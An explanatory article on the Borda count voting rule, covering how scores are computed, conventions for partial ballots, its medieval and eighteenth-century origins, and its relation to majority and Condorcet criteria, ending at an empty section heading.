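# The Borda count: how it scores rankings, how it can be manipulated, and how it combines classifiers

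## What is a Borda count, and how is it computed?

The Borda count is a method for combining many rankings of the same options into one result. Each voter ranks the options, and each option gets points from every ballot, with more points for higher positions. The option with the most points wins, and the totals also rank the rest. The method is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, an eighteenth-century French mathematician and naval officer, though others had the idea before him. Slovenia uses it to elect two members of parliament for its Italian and Hungarian minorities, and the weekly Top 25 rankings in American college sport use a version of it.

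Voting theorists call all the options candidates, including options that are not people. Borda remarked in *On elections by ballot* that a society deciding between several proposed opinions is holding a kind of election, and that the same rules apply.

### Ballots, points and ranks

A ballot is one voter's ranking of the candidates from best to worst, and a profile is the full collection of ballots. A positional rule fixes a number of points for each position on the ballot and adds up each candidate's points. The simplest is plurality, the most familiar voting rule, which gives 1 point for first place and 0 for every other place, so the candidate with the most first preferences wins, even without a majority. Nauru elects its parliament with a positional rule that gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. In a Borda count, the points fall by the same amount from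 each position to the next.

One can also read ballots two candidates at a time. A one-to-one comparison of X and Y counts how many voters rank X above Y and how many rank Y above X, regardless of where they rank the other candidates.

Suppose there are m candidates and n voters. First place on a ballot is worth m − 1 points, second place m − 2, and so on down to 0 for last place. If r(x, v) is the position of candidate x on voter v's ballot, the Borda score of x is

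B(x) = the sum, over all voters v, of m − r(x, v).

The quantity m − r(x, v) is the number of candidates that v ranks below x. A candidate's Borda score is therefore the number of candidates ranked below it, summed over all ballots.

Many accounts instead give m points for first place, down to 1 for last. Borda did too, but he started from a more general rule in which the places, from last to first, are worth a, a + b, a + 2b and so on. When every ballot is complete, the choice of a and b doesn't affect the order of the candidates, provided b is positive. Candidate x receives a from each of the n ballots, so its total is na + b × B(x), and na and b are the same for every candidate. Counting from m down to 1 sets both a and b to 1, which adds n to every total.

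Sorting candidates by average rank also gives the same order. Summing the formula over the voters gives B(x) = n × (m − average rank of x), so the candidate with the highest Borda score has the lowest average rank. In *How to aggregate Top-lists*, a study of merging ranked lists such as results from several search engines, Mathieu and Mauras (2018) therefore treat "sort by average rank" and "Borda's method" as two names for the same procedure.

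### Borda's 21 electors

Borda's own example has three candidates and 21 electors, who vote as follows.

| Electors | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 7 | A | C | B |
| 7 | B | C | A |
| 6 | C | B | A |

Under plurality, A wins with 8 votes, against 7 for B and 6 for C. The Borda count depends on how often each candidate comes first, second and third.

| Candidate | Firsts | Seconds | Thirds | Score at 3, 2, 1 | Score at 2, 1, 0 | Average rank |
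| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 8 | 0 | 13 | 24 + 0 + 13 = 37 | 16 | 2.24 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 21 + 14 + 7 = 42 | 21 | 2.00 |
| C | 6 | 14 | 1 | 18 + 28 + 1 = 47 | 26 | 1.76 |

C wins, B is second and A is last, the reverse of the plurality order. Each candidate's scores in the two columns differ by 21, one point per elector.

Borda thought plurality chose the wrong winner here. Thirteen of the 21 electors put A last, but they split almost evenly between B and C, so neither reached A's 8 first preferences. Borda compared B and C to two athletes who exhaust themselves against each other and then lose to a weaker third. He argued that a plurality ballot carries too little information, because an elector who names B shows that they prefer B to everyone else, but not whether they consider C a close second or a distant last.

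The example is constructed, and on real ballots the two rules usually agree. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (Fox and Bruyns, 2025) cites a comparison of voting methods on American elections in which plurality and one variant of the Borda count chose the same winner about 76% of the time, the lowest agreement between any pair of methods compared.

### The same score from one-to-one comparisons

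Write N(x, y) for the number of voters who rank x above y. Then, on complete ballots,

B(x) = the sum, over all rivals y, of N(x, y).

The Borda score of a candidate x is the total number of votes x would receive in separate two-way contests against each of the other candidates.

To prove this, we count x's points in two ways. On each ballot, x gets one point for every candidate ranked below it, so each point corresponds to a pair of a voter v and a rival y, where v ranks x above y. Adding up these pairs by voter gives the Borda score as first defined, and adding them up by rival gives the formula above, since each rival y contributes N(x, y).

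Borda argued this slightly differently, for three candidates. Let a candidate have f first places, s second places and t third places among E electors, so that f + s + t = E. At 3, 2 and 1 points, its score is 3f + 2s + t, which equals E + 2f + s. E is the same for every candidate, so we can drop it. The remaining 2f + s is the candidate's vote total in the two-way contests, because an elector who ranks it first would vote for it in both, one who ranks it second in one, and one who ranks it third in neither. He added that the argument also works for more than three candidates.

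In the example all three contests happen to end 13 to 8:

| Contest | Result |
| --- | --- |
| A against B | A 8, B 13 |
| A against C | A 8, C 13 |
| B against C | B 8, C 13 |

A's total is 8 + 8 = 16, B's is 13 + 8 = 21 and C's is 13 + 13 = 26, the same numbers as in the 2, 1, 0 column above.

Borda thought the two-way contests were awkward in practice. Three candidates need three contests, ten need 45, and m candidates need m(m − 1)/2. He preferred a ranked ballot because it shows the voter's choice between every pair of candidates at once.

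One can also subtract the votes against a candidate from the votes for it. Terzopoulou and Endriss, in *The Borda Class*, call the result the symmetric Borda score. It equals 2B(x) − n(m − 1), so it ranks the candidates in the same order as B(x). In the example, it is −10 for A, 0 for B and +10 for C.

### Other rules on the same ballots

A Condorcet winner is a candidate who beats every other candidate in one-to-one majority votes, and a Condorcet loser is one who loses to every other candidate. Both are named after the Marquis de Condorcet, Borda's contemporary. Among the 21 electors, C is the Condorcet winner and A, the plurality winner, is the Condorcet loser.

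A profile may have neither. In their lecture notes *Voting Rules*, Procaccia and Singh (2026) describe three voters who rank the candidates ABC, CAB and BCA, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Every candidate has a Borda score of 3. The Borda count does not break such a tie, so organisers need a separate tie-break, often a coin toss or a randomly chosen ballot.

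Two more rules serve as points of comparison:

- **Instant-runoff voting** repeatedly removes the candidate with the fewest first preferences and passes those ballots to the next remaining name, until one candidate has a majority.
- **Copeland's rule** gives a candidate one point for each one-to-one comparison it wins and half a point for each tie, and elects the candidate with the most points.

On Borda's ballots, instant-runoff voting eliminates C first because C has the fewest first preferences, 6. All six of those voters rank B second, so B then beats A by 13 to 8. Copeland's rule gives C two points, B one and A none. The same 21 ballots elect A under plurality, B under instant-runoff voting, and C under both Copeland's rule and the Borda count.

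Copeland's rule and the Borda count both use one-to-one comparisons, but Copeland's rule counts the contests a candidate wins, while the Borda count adds up the votes the candidate receives in them. The two can elect different candidates, as in a four-candidate example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*. There are again 21 voters: 3 rank the candidates ABCD, 5 rank them ACBD, 7 BDCA and 6 CBDA. Copeland's rule elects C, which wins all three of its contests, by 13 to 8 against A, 11 to 10 against B and 14 to 7 against D. Those votes give C a Borda score of 38. B wins the Borda count with 44, because it gets 10 votes in its loss to C, 13 against A and all 21 against D. Voting theorists have disagreed since Borda and Condorcet about whether a 21–0 win over a weak candidate should outweigh a one-vote loss to a strong one.

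### Ties and unfinished ballots

The ballots so far have all been complete, but real ballots often aren't. Narodytska and Walsh (2014), in *The Computational Impact of Partial Votes on Strategic Voting*, describe the Dublin North constituency in Ireland's 1992 general election, where voters could rank as many of the 12 candidates as they liked. The median voter ranked four, and 8.3% ranked all 12. Some authorities limit how many candidates a voter can rank, as Minneapolis does by allowing at most three for its city council. Neither place uses a Borda count, but a Borda count on such ballots would need a rule for scoring unranked candidates. Borda's memoir doesn't give one because he assumed that each elector would rank every candidate.

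Scoring an incomplete ballot usually starts with treating all unranked candidates as tied below the ranked ones. Narodytska and Walsh describe three ways to score a ballot that ranks A first and B second in a four-candidate election and leaves C and D blank.

| Convention | A | B | C | D | Points handed out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rounding up | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Averaging | 3 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 6 |
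| Rounding down | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Under *rounding up*, ranked candidates keep the points they would have had on a complete ballot and the rest get nothing. *Averaging* splits the remaining points, here the 1 and the 0 for third and fourth place, equally among the unranked candidates. *Rounding down* gives the last ranked candidate 1 point, the one above 2, and so on. If the voter ranks k candidates out of m, the candidate in position i gets m − i points under rounding up and averaging, and k − i + 1 under rounding down. Unranked candidates get (m − k − 1)/2 points under averaging and 0 under the other two conventions.

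The conventions look less arbitrary in terms of one-to-one comparisons. The ballot leaves only C against D undecided. Rounding up gives neither of them a vote in that comparison, and averaging gives each half a vote. Giving each a full vote produces the scores 3, 2, 1, 1. *Campaigns for Lazy Voters* (Baumeister, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2012) calls this optimistic scoring. It is equivalent to rounding down, which gives every candidate one point less, for scores of 2, 1, 0, 0. The same reasoning applies to ties higher up the ballot. If a voter puts A and B level at the top, then C, then D, averaging gives A and B 2.5 points each, while giving neither a vote against the other leaves them with 2 each.

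Rounding up, also known as pessimistic scoring, is the most common of the three conventions, according to Kamwa in *Scoring Rules, Ballot Truncation, and the Truncation Paradox*. Baumeister and colleagues report that Slovenia and Kiribati have used it. Duchin and Tapp (2026), in *Metric geometry for ranking-based voting*, favour it on mathematical grounds. They measure the distance between two ballots by small edits, such as swapping two names or dropping the last one, and find that rounding up fits such distances while averaging, the only other convention they compare, does not. Fox and Bruyns prefer averaging because every ballot then carries the same total number of points, so no voter counts for more than another. Rounding down, which the Irish Green Party has used in internal elections under the name "modified Borda count", rewards voters for ranking more candidates. Emerson (2013),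 in *The original Borda count and partial voting*, argues that it is also closest to Borda's own formula, if that formula is read as giving 1 point to the last preference *cast*.

With incomplete ballots, it also matters whether the count starts at m − 1 or at m. The two were equivalent earlier because every candidate received the extra point. If unranked candidates stay at 0, only the ranked ones receive it, and the gap between the two groups widens. On a ballot that ranks three of five candidates, Zhou, Wang and Guo (2024), in *Controlling Borda Elections by Adding or Deleting either Votes or Candidates*, round up from m − 1 and give the ranked candidates 4, 3 and 2 points. Fox and Bruyns describe a version that starts at m and gives them 5, 4 and 3. Both versions give the unranked candidates 0, so the third-ranked candidate leads them by 2 points in the first version and by 3 in the second.

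The choice of convention can decide an election. Terzopoulou and Endriss give an example with four candidates and three voters. One voter ranks A then B, as in the table above, another ranks only B, and the third ranks all four in the order C, D, A, B.

| Convention | A | B | C | D | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rounding up | 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 | B |
| Averaging | 5 | 5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | A and B tie |
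| Rounding down | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | A and C tie |

Most of the difference comes from the ballot that ranks B alone. On that ballot, rounding up puts B three points ahead of every other candidate, averaging puts B two points ahead, and rounding down puts B one point ahead. With the same ballots, B wins outright under rounding up and ties for last place under rounding down.

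## Who invented it: Borda, Llull or Nicholas of Cusa?

Nicholas of Cusa, a German church lawyer and later cardinal, gave the earliest known description of the Borda count in about 1433, when he proposed it for electing the ruler of the Holy Roman Empire. Borda reinvented it in Paris more than three centuries later, apparently without knowing of Nicholas. Ramon Llull, a Majorcan philosopher and missionary who wrote about elections before 1300, anticipated a modern voting rule, almost certainly Copeland's, though some writers credit him with Borda's.

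### Llull's three elections

Llull (c. 1232–1316) designed his elections for religious communities that needed an abbess, a prior or a bishop. He thought that God already knew who was worthiest and that a good procedure would lead the electors to that person. In *Llull's Writings on Electoral Systems* (2001), Hägele and Pukelsheim printed and translated his three texts on elections. In all three, the electors compare candidates two at a time, and most or all of the electors are candidates themselves.

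The oldest text, *Artifitium electionis personarum*, probably dates from before 1283. It survives in a single fifteenth-century copy in the Vatican, which Hägele and Pukelsheim were the first to edit. In the election it describes, sixteen people each receive a letter, and a triangular chart lists all 120 pairs of letters. Everyone swears to judge by holiness of life, knowledge and wisdom, and disposition of heart. The first pair then leave the hall, the other fourteen vote on which of the two is worthier, and the person with more votes gets a dot next to their letter. If the votes are equal, both get a dot. After all 120 contests, the person with the most dots wins. If several people tie, the others vote again on those who tied, and if that vote is also tied, the winner is chosen by lot.

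This is Copeland's rule, except that a tied contest earns each candidate a full point and not half a point.

The second text is a chapter of Llull's novel *Blanquerna*, from about 1283. Twenty nuns need a new abbess, and one of them, Natana, explains a method she has heard of. The nuns first choose seven electors, who agree on a list of candidates. In Natana's example, the candidates are the seven electors and two other nuns. The electors compare all 36 pairs of candidates on four standards, including love of God and hatred of vice. They record each pair in a cell of a chart and elect the candidate with "the most votes in the most cells". The nuns adopt the method and elect Natana.

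Llull dated the third text, *De arte eleccionis*, 1 July 1299, in Paris. In it he leaves out most of the comparisons. Two candidates stand up, and the others say openly which one they prefer. The loser sits down, the next candidate faces the winner, and whoever wins the last contest takes office. Nine candidates need 8 contests instead of 36, and sixteen need 15 instead of 120. Hägele and Pukelsheim estimate that all 120 contests would have taken 10 to 20 hours, and that the shorter procedure might have taken no more than one hour.

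With this shortcut, the result can depend on the order in which candidates stand up. In the three-voter cycle described earlier, whoever enters last wins. A Condorcet winner wins whenever they enter, since nobody can beat them. Llull also gave no rule for a tied contest, although the procedure needs a single winner from each contest to continue. Nobody knows whether any community ever used one of his three systems.

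### "The most votes in the most cells"

The case for Llull as the inventor of the Borda count depends on how one reads that phrase in *Blanquerna*. McLean, Lorrey and Colomer, in *Social Choice in Medieval Europe*, describe two readings. One is to add up all the votes a candidate receives in her contests, which gives her Borda score. The words "in the most cells" are then redundant, because each of the nine candidates appears in exactly eight cells. The other reading is to count the cells in which she has more votes than her opponent, which gives Copeland's rule. The two readings can elect different people, as the earlier four-candidate example showed.

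Even on the first reading, the method doesn't match Borda's exactly. The two nuns being compared don't vote, so five electors judge a contest between two electors, six judge a contest between an elector and an outsider, and all seven judge the contest between the two outsiders. An elector can therefore receive at most 42 votes, and an outsider 49. Adding up votes would thus favor the outsiders in a way that counting won cells would not. This advantage is only weak evidence about what Llull meant, since he may not have noticed it. He recommended an odd number of electors but overlooked the three-to-three ties that can occur when six of them vote.

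Natana's instructions for recording votes are more informative. Electors are to write down, for each pair, who has the most votes. Hägele and Pukelsheim argue that they write down only a name, in which case there would be no vote totals to add up at the end. Natana also mentions cells in which each candidate's votes appear, but they point out that Llull used the Catalan word *veus* both for the electors' votes and for the points that candidates win. They trace some of the later confusion to Martin Honecker, who rediscovered *De arte eleccionis* in 1937. Honecker equated the candidate with the most votes overall with the one who wins the most contests when he described the winner in *Blanquerna*.

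The other two texts contain no such ambiguity. The electors in the *Artifitium* mark one dot per win, whatever the margin, and those in *De arte eleccionis* keep no running total. McLean and colleagues concluded that Llull proposed Copeland's rule and "may have proposed" Borda's. Colomer (2013), one of those colleagues, later read the texts closely and concluded in *Ramon Llull* that Llull never proposed a count based on rank order.

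Some machine-learning papers, including Malmasi's work on combining classifiers (programs that assign inputs to categories), nevertheless credit Llull with the Borda count. That claim depends on the less likely reading of one sentence in a novel. The texts do support calling Llull the first person known to have proposed Copeland's rule.

### Nicholas of Cusa's ballots

Nicholas of Cusa (1401–1464) had practical reasons to think about elections. He went to the Council of Basel as the lawyer for a man who had lost the 1430 election for bishop of Trier and still claimed the office. While there, in 1433 and 1434, he wrote *De concordantia catholica*, a treatise on the church and the empire. One chapter sets out a procedure for the seven prince-electors to choose the empire's ruler. Hägele and Pukelsheim (2004), in *Die Wahlsysteme des Nicolaus Cusanus*, translate the chapter into German and examine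 how the procedure would have worked.

Nicholas's example has ten candidates. Each elector receives ten slips of paper, each with one candidate's name and the numbers 1 to 10. He goes off alone, or with a secretary if he can't read, and marks 1 on the slip of the candidate he thinks least suitable, 2 on the next, and so on up to 10 for the best. All the electors drop their slips into an empty sack. A priest draws the slips out one by one and reads out the name and the marked number, and a man skilled in arithmetic writes the numbers next to each name and adds them up. The candidate with the highest total wins.

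This is a Borda count with 1 point for last place, the same scale Borda used in his example. Each elector gives out 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 points, so seven electors give out 385. Hägele and Pukelsheim know of no earlier source that describes or even hints at adding up ranks.

Nicholas wanted the electors to use the same ink and similar pens, and to agree on the length of the stroke they used to mark a number, so that nobody could recognise a ballot. Llull had argued in 1299 for open voting, because electors would be ashamed to choose badly in front of their colleagues. McLean and colleagues attribute the difference to the setting, since Llull's monks and nuns had to go on living together, while Nicholas's princes met for one election and suspected each other of making deals.

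One of his safeguards could backfire. If a secular elector was himself a candidate, Nicholas withheld the slip with that elector's name so that he couldn't rank himself first. If the other six electors all give such a candidate 10 points, he gets 60. But if all seven give the same rival 9 points, the rival gets 63 and wins, even though everyone who could rank the first man ranked him first.

Hägele and Pukelsheim also invented a set of ballots for the election of 1411, with ten candidates and a different favourite for each elector. Sigismund of Luxembourg, the real winner that year, comes first with 40 points out of a possible 70, although no elector ranks him in his top four. The other nine candidates have 38 or 39 points. They doubt that the princes would have accepted such a result, or given up open bargaining for a secret ballot. Charles V, who won the 1519 election, spent 851,918 guilders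 on it. Hägele and Pukelsheim have found no sign that anyone used the scheme.

Nicholas returned to the idea in 1451 for church offices. In one version, the electors vote while the current office-holder is alive, and their ballots stay sealed until he dies. If the winner has died in the meantime, the runner-up takes the post. This version uses the Borda count's full ranking of candidates, which an election for a single ruler doesn't need.

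### Did Nicholas get it from Llull?

Nicholas had access to Llull's work. The only known copy of *De arte eleccionis* comes from his library and is probably in his handwriting, and he was copying Llull's writings in Paris in 1428. But his electoral system is too different from the one in that text to have been taken from it. Llull's electors vote aloud in a series of knockout contests, while Nicholas's rank every candidate in secret. Gerhard Kallen, the editor of *De concordantia catholica*, was therefore wrong when he added a note in 1959 saying that Nicholas had taken his system from Llull's text.

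Historians disagree about how well Nicholas understood what he had copied. McLean and colleagues think he understood Llull's method and deliberately rejected it. They point to his claim that his method includes all the comparisons and "syllogisms" an elector could make. A syllogism has at least three parts, so he may have been thinking of an elector who prefers A to B and B to C, and therefore A to C. A ranked ballot records all three preferences, while a knockout can skip some of the comparisons.

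Hägele and Pukelsheim suspect that Nicholas never followed the details. He annotated many of his other copies of Llull, but not this one. In four places the copy has a long "s" where Llull's chart needs a "c". The two letters look alike in one formal medieval script, but Llull doesn't assign "s" to any candidate, so a copyist who was following the argument should have noticed the error. This evidence is indirect, and it is weaker if a hired scribe made the copy, which Hägele and Pukelsheim leave open. Both accounts agree that adding up ranks was Nicholas's own idea. Llull may have interested him in designing elections, but he probably didn't know the *Artifitium*, the Llull text with the clearest scoring rule.

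### Borda's three dates

Writers date Borda's memoir to 1770, 1781 or 1784. It appeared in the Paris Academy of Sciences' volume for 1781, which the Academy printed in 1784. A footnote to the title says that Borda presented the ideas to the Academy on 16 June 1770.

Brian (2008), in *Condorcet and Borda in 1784. Misfits and Documents*, reconstructed the events from the Academy's minutes. On 14 July 1784 Condorcet, the Academy's permanent secretary, announced a book on the mathematics of majority decisions. Two referees reported on it three days later. On 21 July Borda read his memoir to the Academy, which Brian interprets as a claim to priority. The Academy had settled the contents of the 1781 volume in April, but Condorcet, who edited it, added Borda's memoir at the last minute.

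No historian has found the 1770 paper or any archival trace of it. Condorcet's summary of the memoir in the same volume repeats the 1770 date, but he may have taken it from Borda. Brian still finds the claim plausible, because academicians were discussing reforms of their institution in the late 1760s and Borda could well have raised the subject of its elections. The secure date is therefore 1784, and 1770 is Borda's own claim. Condorcet also called Borda's observations "absolutely new" in his summary. Nicholas's version was about 350 years old by then, but scholars had forgotten it.

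### The Academy tries it out

The Academy later used the method to elect its own members, though accounts differ on when it began. Barnett writes in *The French Connection* that the method was adopted on the recommendation of the historian and politician Pierre Daunou in 1795, when the National Institute replaced the royal academies. *Jean-Charles de Borda*, a short online biography that draws on Jean Mascart's 1919 life of Borda, gives year VI of the revolutionary calendar (1797–98). According to *Mathematical derivation of an election system* (1953), the Academy adopted it soon after the memoir.

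In March 1800 Napoleon Bonaparte, who had become a member of the Institute under Borda's method and briefly served as its president, asked for a review of the voting system. Daunou carried it out and changed his mind about the method. In his report of July 1801 he objected that the gap between two candidates' totals depends on how many others are standing and where voters rank them, even if no voter changes their preference between the two. He preferred Condorcet's one-to-one comparisons and repeated Condorcet's criticisms of Borda.

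According to Mascart, the Institute had apparently abandoned the method by year VIII (1799–1800), under Bonaparte's influence. Bonaparte did make his request that year, but Barnett reports that the Institute kept using the Borda count for some types of election after Daunou's review, so it seems to have restricted the method rather than dropped it. The objection Barnett quotes from Daunou's report concerns the effect of other candidates, not dishonest voting.

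Borda's best-known remark, "My scheme is intended only for honest men," was supposedly his answer to someone who pointed out that a voter could help a favourite by ranking the favourite's strongest rival last. The remark isn't in his memoir. For its source, Barnett cites Mascart's biography, which came out 120 years after Borda's death in February 1799. The story probably goes back to a tribute published in 1800 by the mathematician Sylvestre-François Lacroix, who had known Borda. Even that would be a second-hand report of a conversation, so although Borda probably said something like this, nobody can now check the wording.

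### Lewis Carroll's version

Charles Dodgson, the Oxford mathematician who wrote as Lewis Carroll, proposed a similar method in an 1873 pamphlet on elections at his college, Christ Church. He scored candidates by their rank on each ballot, apparently without having read Borda. Within a few years he had turned to methods based on majorities in one-to-one contests. McLean and colleagues point out that Llull had set out these contests in a grid nearly six centuries before Dodgson, whom historians used to think was the first to do so.

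## How can a candidate lose with a majority of first preferences?

A candidate whom more than half the voters rank first can still lose a Borda count if the other voters rank that candidate low enough. Barnett gives an example with 100 voters.

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 51 | A | B | C |
| 49 | B | C | A |

A has a majority of first preferences, but B wins by 149 points to 102, and C gets 49. Each of A's 51 supporters puts A one point ahead of B, while each of B's 49 supporters puts B two points ahead of A. A therefore gains 51 points on B and loses 98, which leaves B ahead by 47.

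C can't win, but the result depends on where B's supporters place C. If all 49 ranked A second and C last, A would win by 151 to 149. If three of them ranked A last instead, B would win by 149 to 148.

The majority criterion requires that a candidate ranked first by a majority of voters wins. Plurality, instant-runoff voting and Copeland's rule all meet it, but the Borda count does not. With three candidates, plurality is the only positional rule that does. Any such rule can be rescaled so that first place is worth 1 point, second place s and third place 0. In the example, A then scores 51 and B scores 49 + 51s, so A wins only if s is below 2/51, or about 0.04. If A's majority is a single vote in a very large electorate, even a tiny s is enough to elect B.

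### How large a majority is safe?

Borda answered this at the end of his memoir, where he asked how many first preferences a plurality winner needs to be sure of also winning the Borda count.

Let there be m candidates and E electors, y of whom rank A first, and compare A with any rival B. On each of those y ballots, A is at least 1 point ahead of B. On each of the other E − y ballots, A is at most m − 1 points behind, which happens when B is first and A last. A's lead over B is therefore at least

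y − (m − 1)(E − y) = my − (m − 1)E.

This is positive when y is greater than (m − 1)E/m, so A is certain to win with more than (m − 1)/m of the first preferences. The threshold cannot be lower, because if A's supporters all rank B second and everyone else ranks B first and A last, A's lead over B is exactly the amount above. In that case, A does not win outright if y is at or below the threshold.

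With three candidates, a candidate needs more than two-thirds of first preferences to be certain of winning. Suppose 66 of 100 voters rank the candidates ABC and 34 rank them BCA. A scores 132 and B scores 66 + 68 = 134, so B wins. If the split is 67 to 33, A scores 134 and B scores 133, so A wins. The threshold rises to three-quarters with four candidates and nine-tenths with ten.

A smaller majority is enough if A's opponents disagree about their favourite. Borda showed that if the runner-up has z first preferences, A is certain to win when y is greater than (z + (m − 2)E)/(m − 1). (The English translation has an error in the line before this formula, but the formula is correct.) With three candidates, if the voters who don't put A first split evenly between B and C, A is certain to win with more than 60% of first preferences.

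If there are at least as many candidates as electors, a candidate is certain to win only if every elector ranks them first. Borda remarked that this would justify the custom of "a nation of the North" of electing its king unanimously. The Academy's summary of his memoir identifies the country as Poland, where the law required unanimity and any nobleman could be elected, but expresses doubt that the lawmakers had this reasoning in mind.

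### Condorcet's 81 voters

A majority favourite beats every rival one to one, so it is always a Condorcet winner. A Condorcet winner need not have a majority of first preferences, and one without a majority can also lose a Borda count. Condorcet gave an example in his 1785 book on majority decisions. He called Borda's method very simple and thought that a good choice of points could avoid many, but not all, of plurality's errors.

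| Voters | Ranking |
| --- | --- |
| 30 | A B C |
| 1 | A C B |
| 29 | B A C |
| 10 | B C A |
| 10 | C A B |
| 1 | C B A |

A beats B by 41 to 40 and C by 60 to 21, so A is the Condorcet winner. B beats C by 69 to 12. Adding up each candidate's votes across these pairwise contests gives B 109 points, A 101 and C 33.

Changing the points doesn't help A. A has 31 first places, 39 second places and 11 third places, while B has 39, 31 and 11. Both get the same points from third places, so B's lead is 8 times the difference between the points for first and second place. B therefore wins under every positional rule that gives more points for first place than for second, including plurality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Fishburn extended this result in 1974 by showing that, for any number m of candidates that is at least three, there are ballots on which every positional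 rule places at least m − 2 candidates above the Condorcet winner.

### What the Borda count guarantees

The Borda count can fail to elect a Condorcet winner, but it never elects a Condorcet loser when all ballots are complete. The proof uses the average score. Each ballot awards 0 + 1 + … + (m − 1) = m(m − 1)/2 points, so with n ballots the m candidates average n(m − 1)/2 points each.

A Condorcet loser gets fewer than n/2 votes in each of its m − 1 one-to-one contests. Its Borda score is the sum of those votes, so it is below the average score of n(m − 1)/2. Some other candidate must therefore score above average and beat it. *Global Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, State-Salient Decision Rules* (2025) gives the same proof for points from m down to 1, where the average is n(m + 1)/2.

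A Condorcet winner gets more than n/2 votes in each contest, so by the same argument it always scores above average. It can't come last, and it always finishes ahead of a Condorcet loser. In the two examples above, the losing Condorcet winners have 102 points against an average of 100, and 101 against an average of 81. A candidate whom more than half the voters rank last can't win, because it loses every one-to-one contest and is therefore a Condorcet loser.

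Incomplete ballots can break the guarantee. Suppose 49 voters rank only A, 26 rank B then C, and 25 rank C then B. A loses to each rival by 51 to 49. Under rounding up, B and C get no points from the 49 ballots for A, and A wins with 98 points against 77 for B and 76 for C. Under averaging, B and C each get half a point from each of those ballots, and B wins with 101.5 points. The proof still holds under averaging because the votes in each pairwise contest then add up to exactly n.

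### How often does the Condorcet winner win?

A rule's Condorcet efficiency is the share of elections with a Condorcet winner in which the rule elects that winner. This share depends heavily on which ballots one assumes.

In *Computations of volumes in five candidates elections*, Bruns and Ichim (2021) calculated the probabilities of election outcomes for five candidates and a very large electorate, using the common assumption that every possible tally of the rankings is equally likely. Five candidates can be ranked in 120 ways, so an election can be described by the share of voters who chose each ranking. These 120 shares add up to 1, so each election is a point in a 119-dimensional shape. The probability of an outcome is the fraction of the shape's volume that satisfies the outcome's conditions, such as "A beats B". Under this assumption, a Condorcet winner exists 75.3% of the time.

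| Rule | Efficiency | With a runoff between the top two |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Borda count | 85.4% | 99.1% |
| Plurality | 61.4% | 83.2% |
| Fewest last places wins | 50.9% | 77.5% |

Under the same assumption, plurality elects a Condorcet loser in 1.8% of all elections.

Efficiency is higher with three candidates. *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012) reports that the best positional rule in this case elects the Condorcet winner 92.5% of the time, only slightly more often than the Borda count.

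Real voters produce some tallies more often than others. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, used surveys from 253 elections in 59 countries. Respondents had rated parties or candidates on an 11-point scale, and the study turned these ratings into rankings. All 212 parliamentary elections had a Condorcet winner. Of the 41 presidential elections, only Peru's in 2011 lacked one, and it too had one when the survey was weighted to correct for under-represented voters. The five-candidate model has no Condorcet winner in a quarter of cases.

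The Borda count's large advantage over plurality also shrinks on real data. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) studies a varied collection that includes Formula 1 results and city rankings. The Borda count and plurality both have an efficiency of 88% on this collection, and instant-runoff voting reaches 94%. The Borda count is steadier, however, as its lowest efficiency on any dataset is 77%, on the Formula 1 data, while plurality drops to 46% and instant-runoff voting to 60% on the city rankings.

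Fox and Bruyns recounted 421 American ranked-choice elections from 2004 to 2023 with five versions of the Borda count. A majority favourite rarely lost, and under some versions never did. But the voters were ranking candidates for instant-runoff elections, and might have ranked them differently for a Borda count.

In at least one of those elections, the Borda count would have helped the Condorcet winner. In Alaska's special election for the US House in August 2022, Nick Begich had the fewest first preferences of the three main candidates. Instant-runoff voting eliminated him and elected Mary Peltola, who also had the most first preferences. Yet voters ranked Begich above Peltola by 87,989 to 79,434 and above Sarah Palin by 101,241 to 63,709. On the ballots that Fox and Bruyns print, Begich wins the Borda count whether one rounds up, averages or rounds down.

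### A defect or a protection?

Majoritarians object that the Borda count can reject a majority's first choice. In the 100-voter example, 51 people prefer A to B and would elect A if only those two stood. B wins only because B's supporters also rank C above A, even though every voter ranks B above C. More generally, a Condorcet winner would beat any single rival, so if anyone else is elected, a majority would vote to replace them with the Condorcet winner. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists Mathias Risse and Steven Brams among those who favour electing the Condorcet winner, and Donald Saari and Michael Dummett among those who favour the Borda winner.

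Defenders of the Borda count point out that all 100 voters rank B first or second, while 49 rank A last. If B wins, the majority gets its second choice instead of its first, and the minority avoids its last choice. On this view, the Borda count protects a broadly acceptable option from being defeated by a narrow majority.

This argument treats one step in rank as the same size anywhere in the ranking and on every ballot. A's supporters might consider B almost as bad as C, but their ballots wouldn't show it. Borda argued that a voter who ranks A, B, C gives no reason to place B closer to A than to C, so equal steps are the neutral assumption. He also held that a given place should count the same on every ballot because all voters are equal. This is a reasonable way to handle missing information, but it doesn't establish that the minority in the example cares more than the majority.

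Saari has a different argument, which doesn't depend on strength of feeling. Saari (1999) calls the Condorcet winner standard "seriously flawed". His case can be made with Condorcet's own 81 voters, whom he divides into three groups:

- 30 voters, with 10 each for ABC, BCA and CAB.
- 3 voters, with 1 each for ACB, CBA and BAC.
- The remaining 48 voters, with 20 for ABC and 28 for BAC.

In each of the first two groups, every candidate comes first, second and third equally often. Saari argues that these 33 voters cancel out and that the other 48, who prefer B to A by 28 to 20, should decide. The 33 voters do cancel out under the Borda count, because they give each candidate 33 points. The last group then adds 76 points for B, 68 for A and none for C.

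The first two groups do affect one-to-one majorities. Their 33 voters prefer A to B by 21 to 12, which turns B's lead of 8 among the other voters into a one-vote win for A. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proved that no method that always elects a Condorcet winner can also ignore such balanced groups.

A majoritarian can reply that 21 of the 33 voters prefer A to B. The 33 ballots balance only when one also considers C, and the majoritarian doesn't think C should matter to a choice between A and B. The disagreement is over independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that the group's ordering of two candidates should depend only on how voters order those two.

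### Repairs by Black, Nanson and Baldwin

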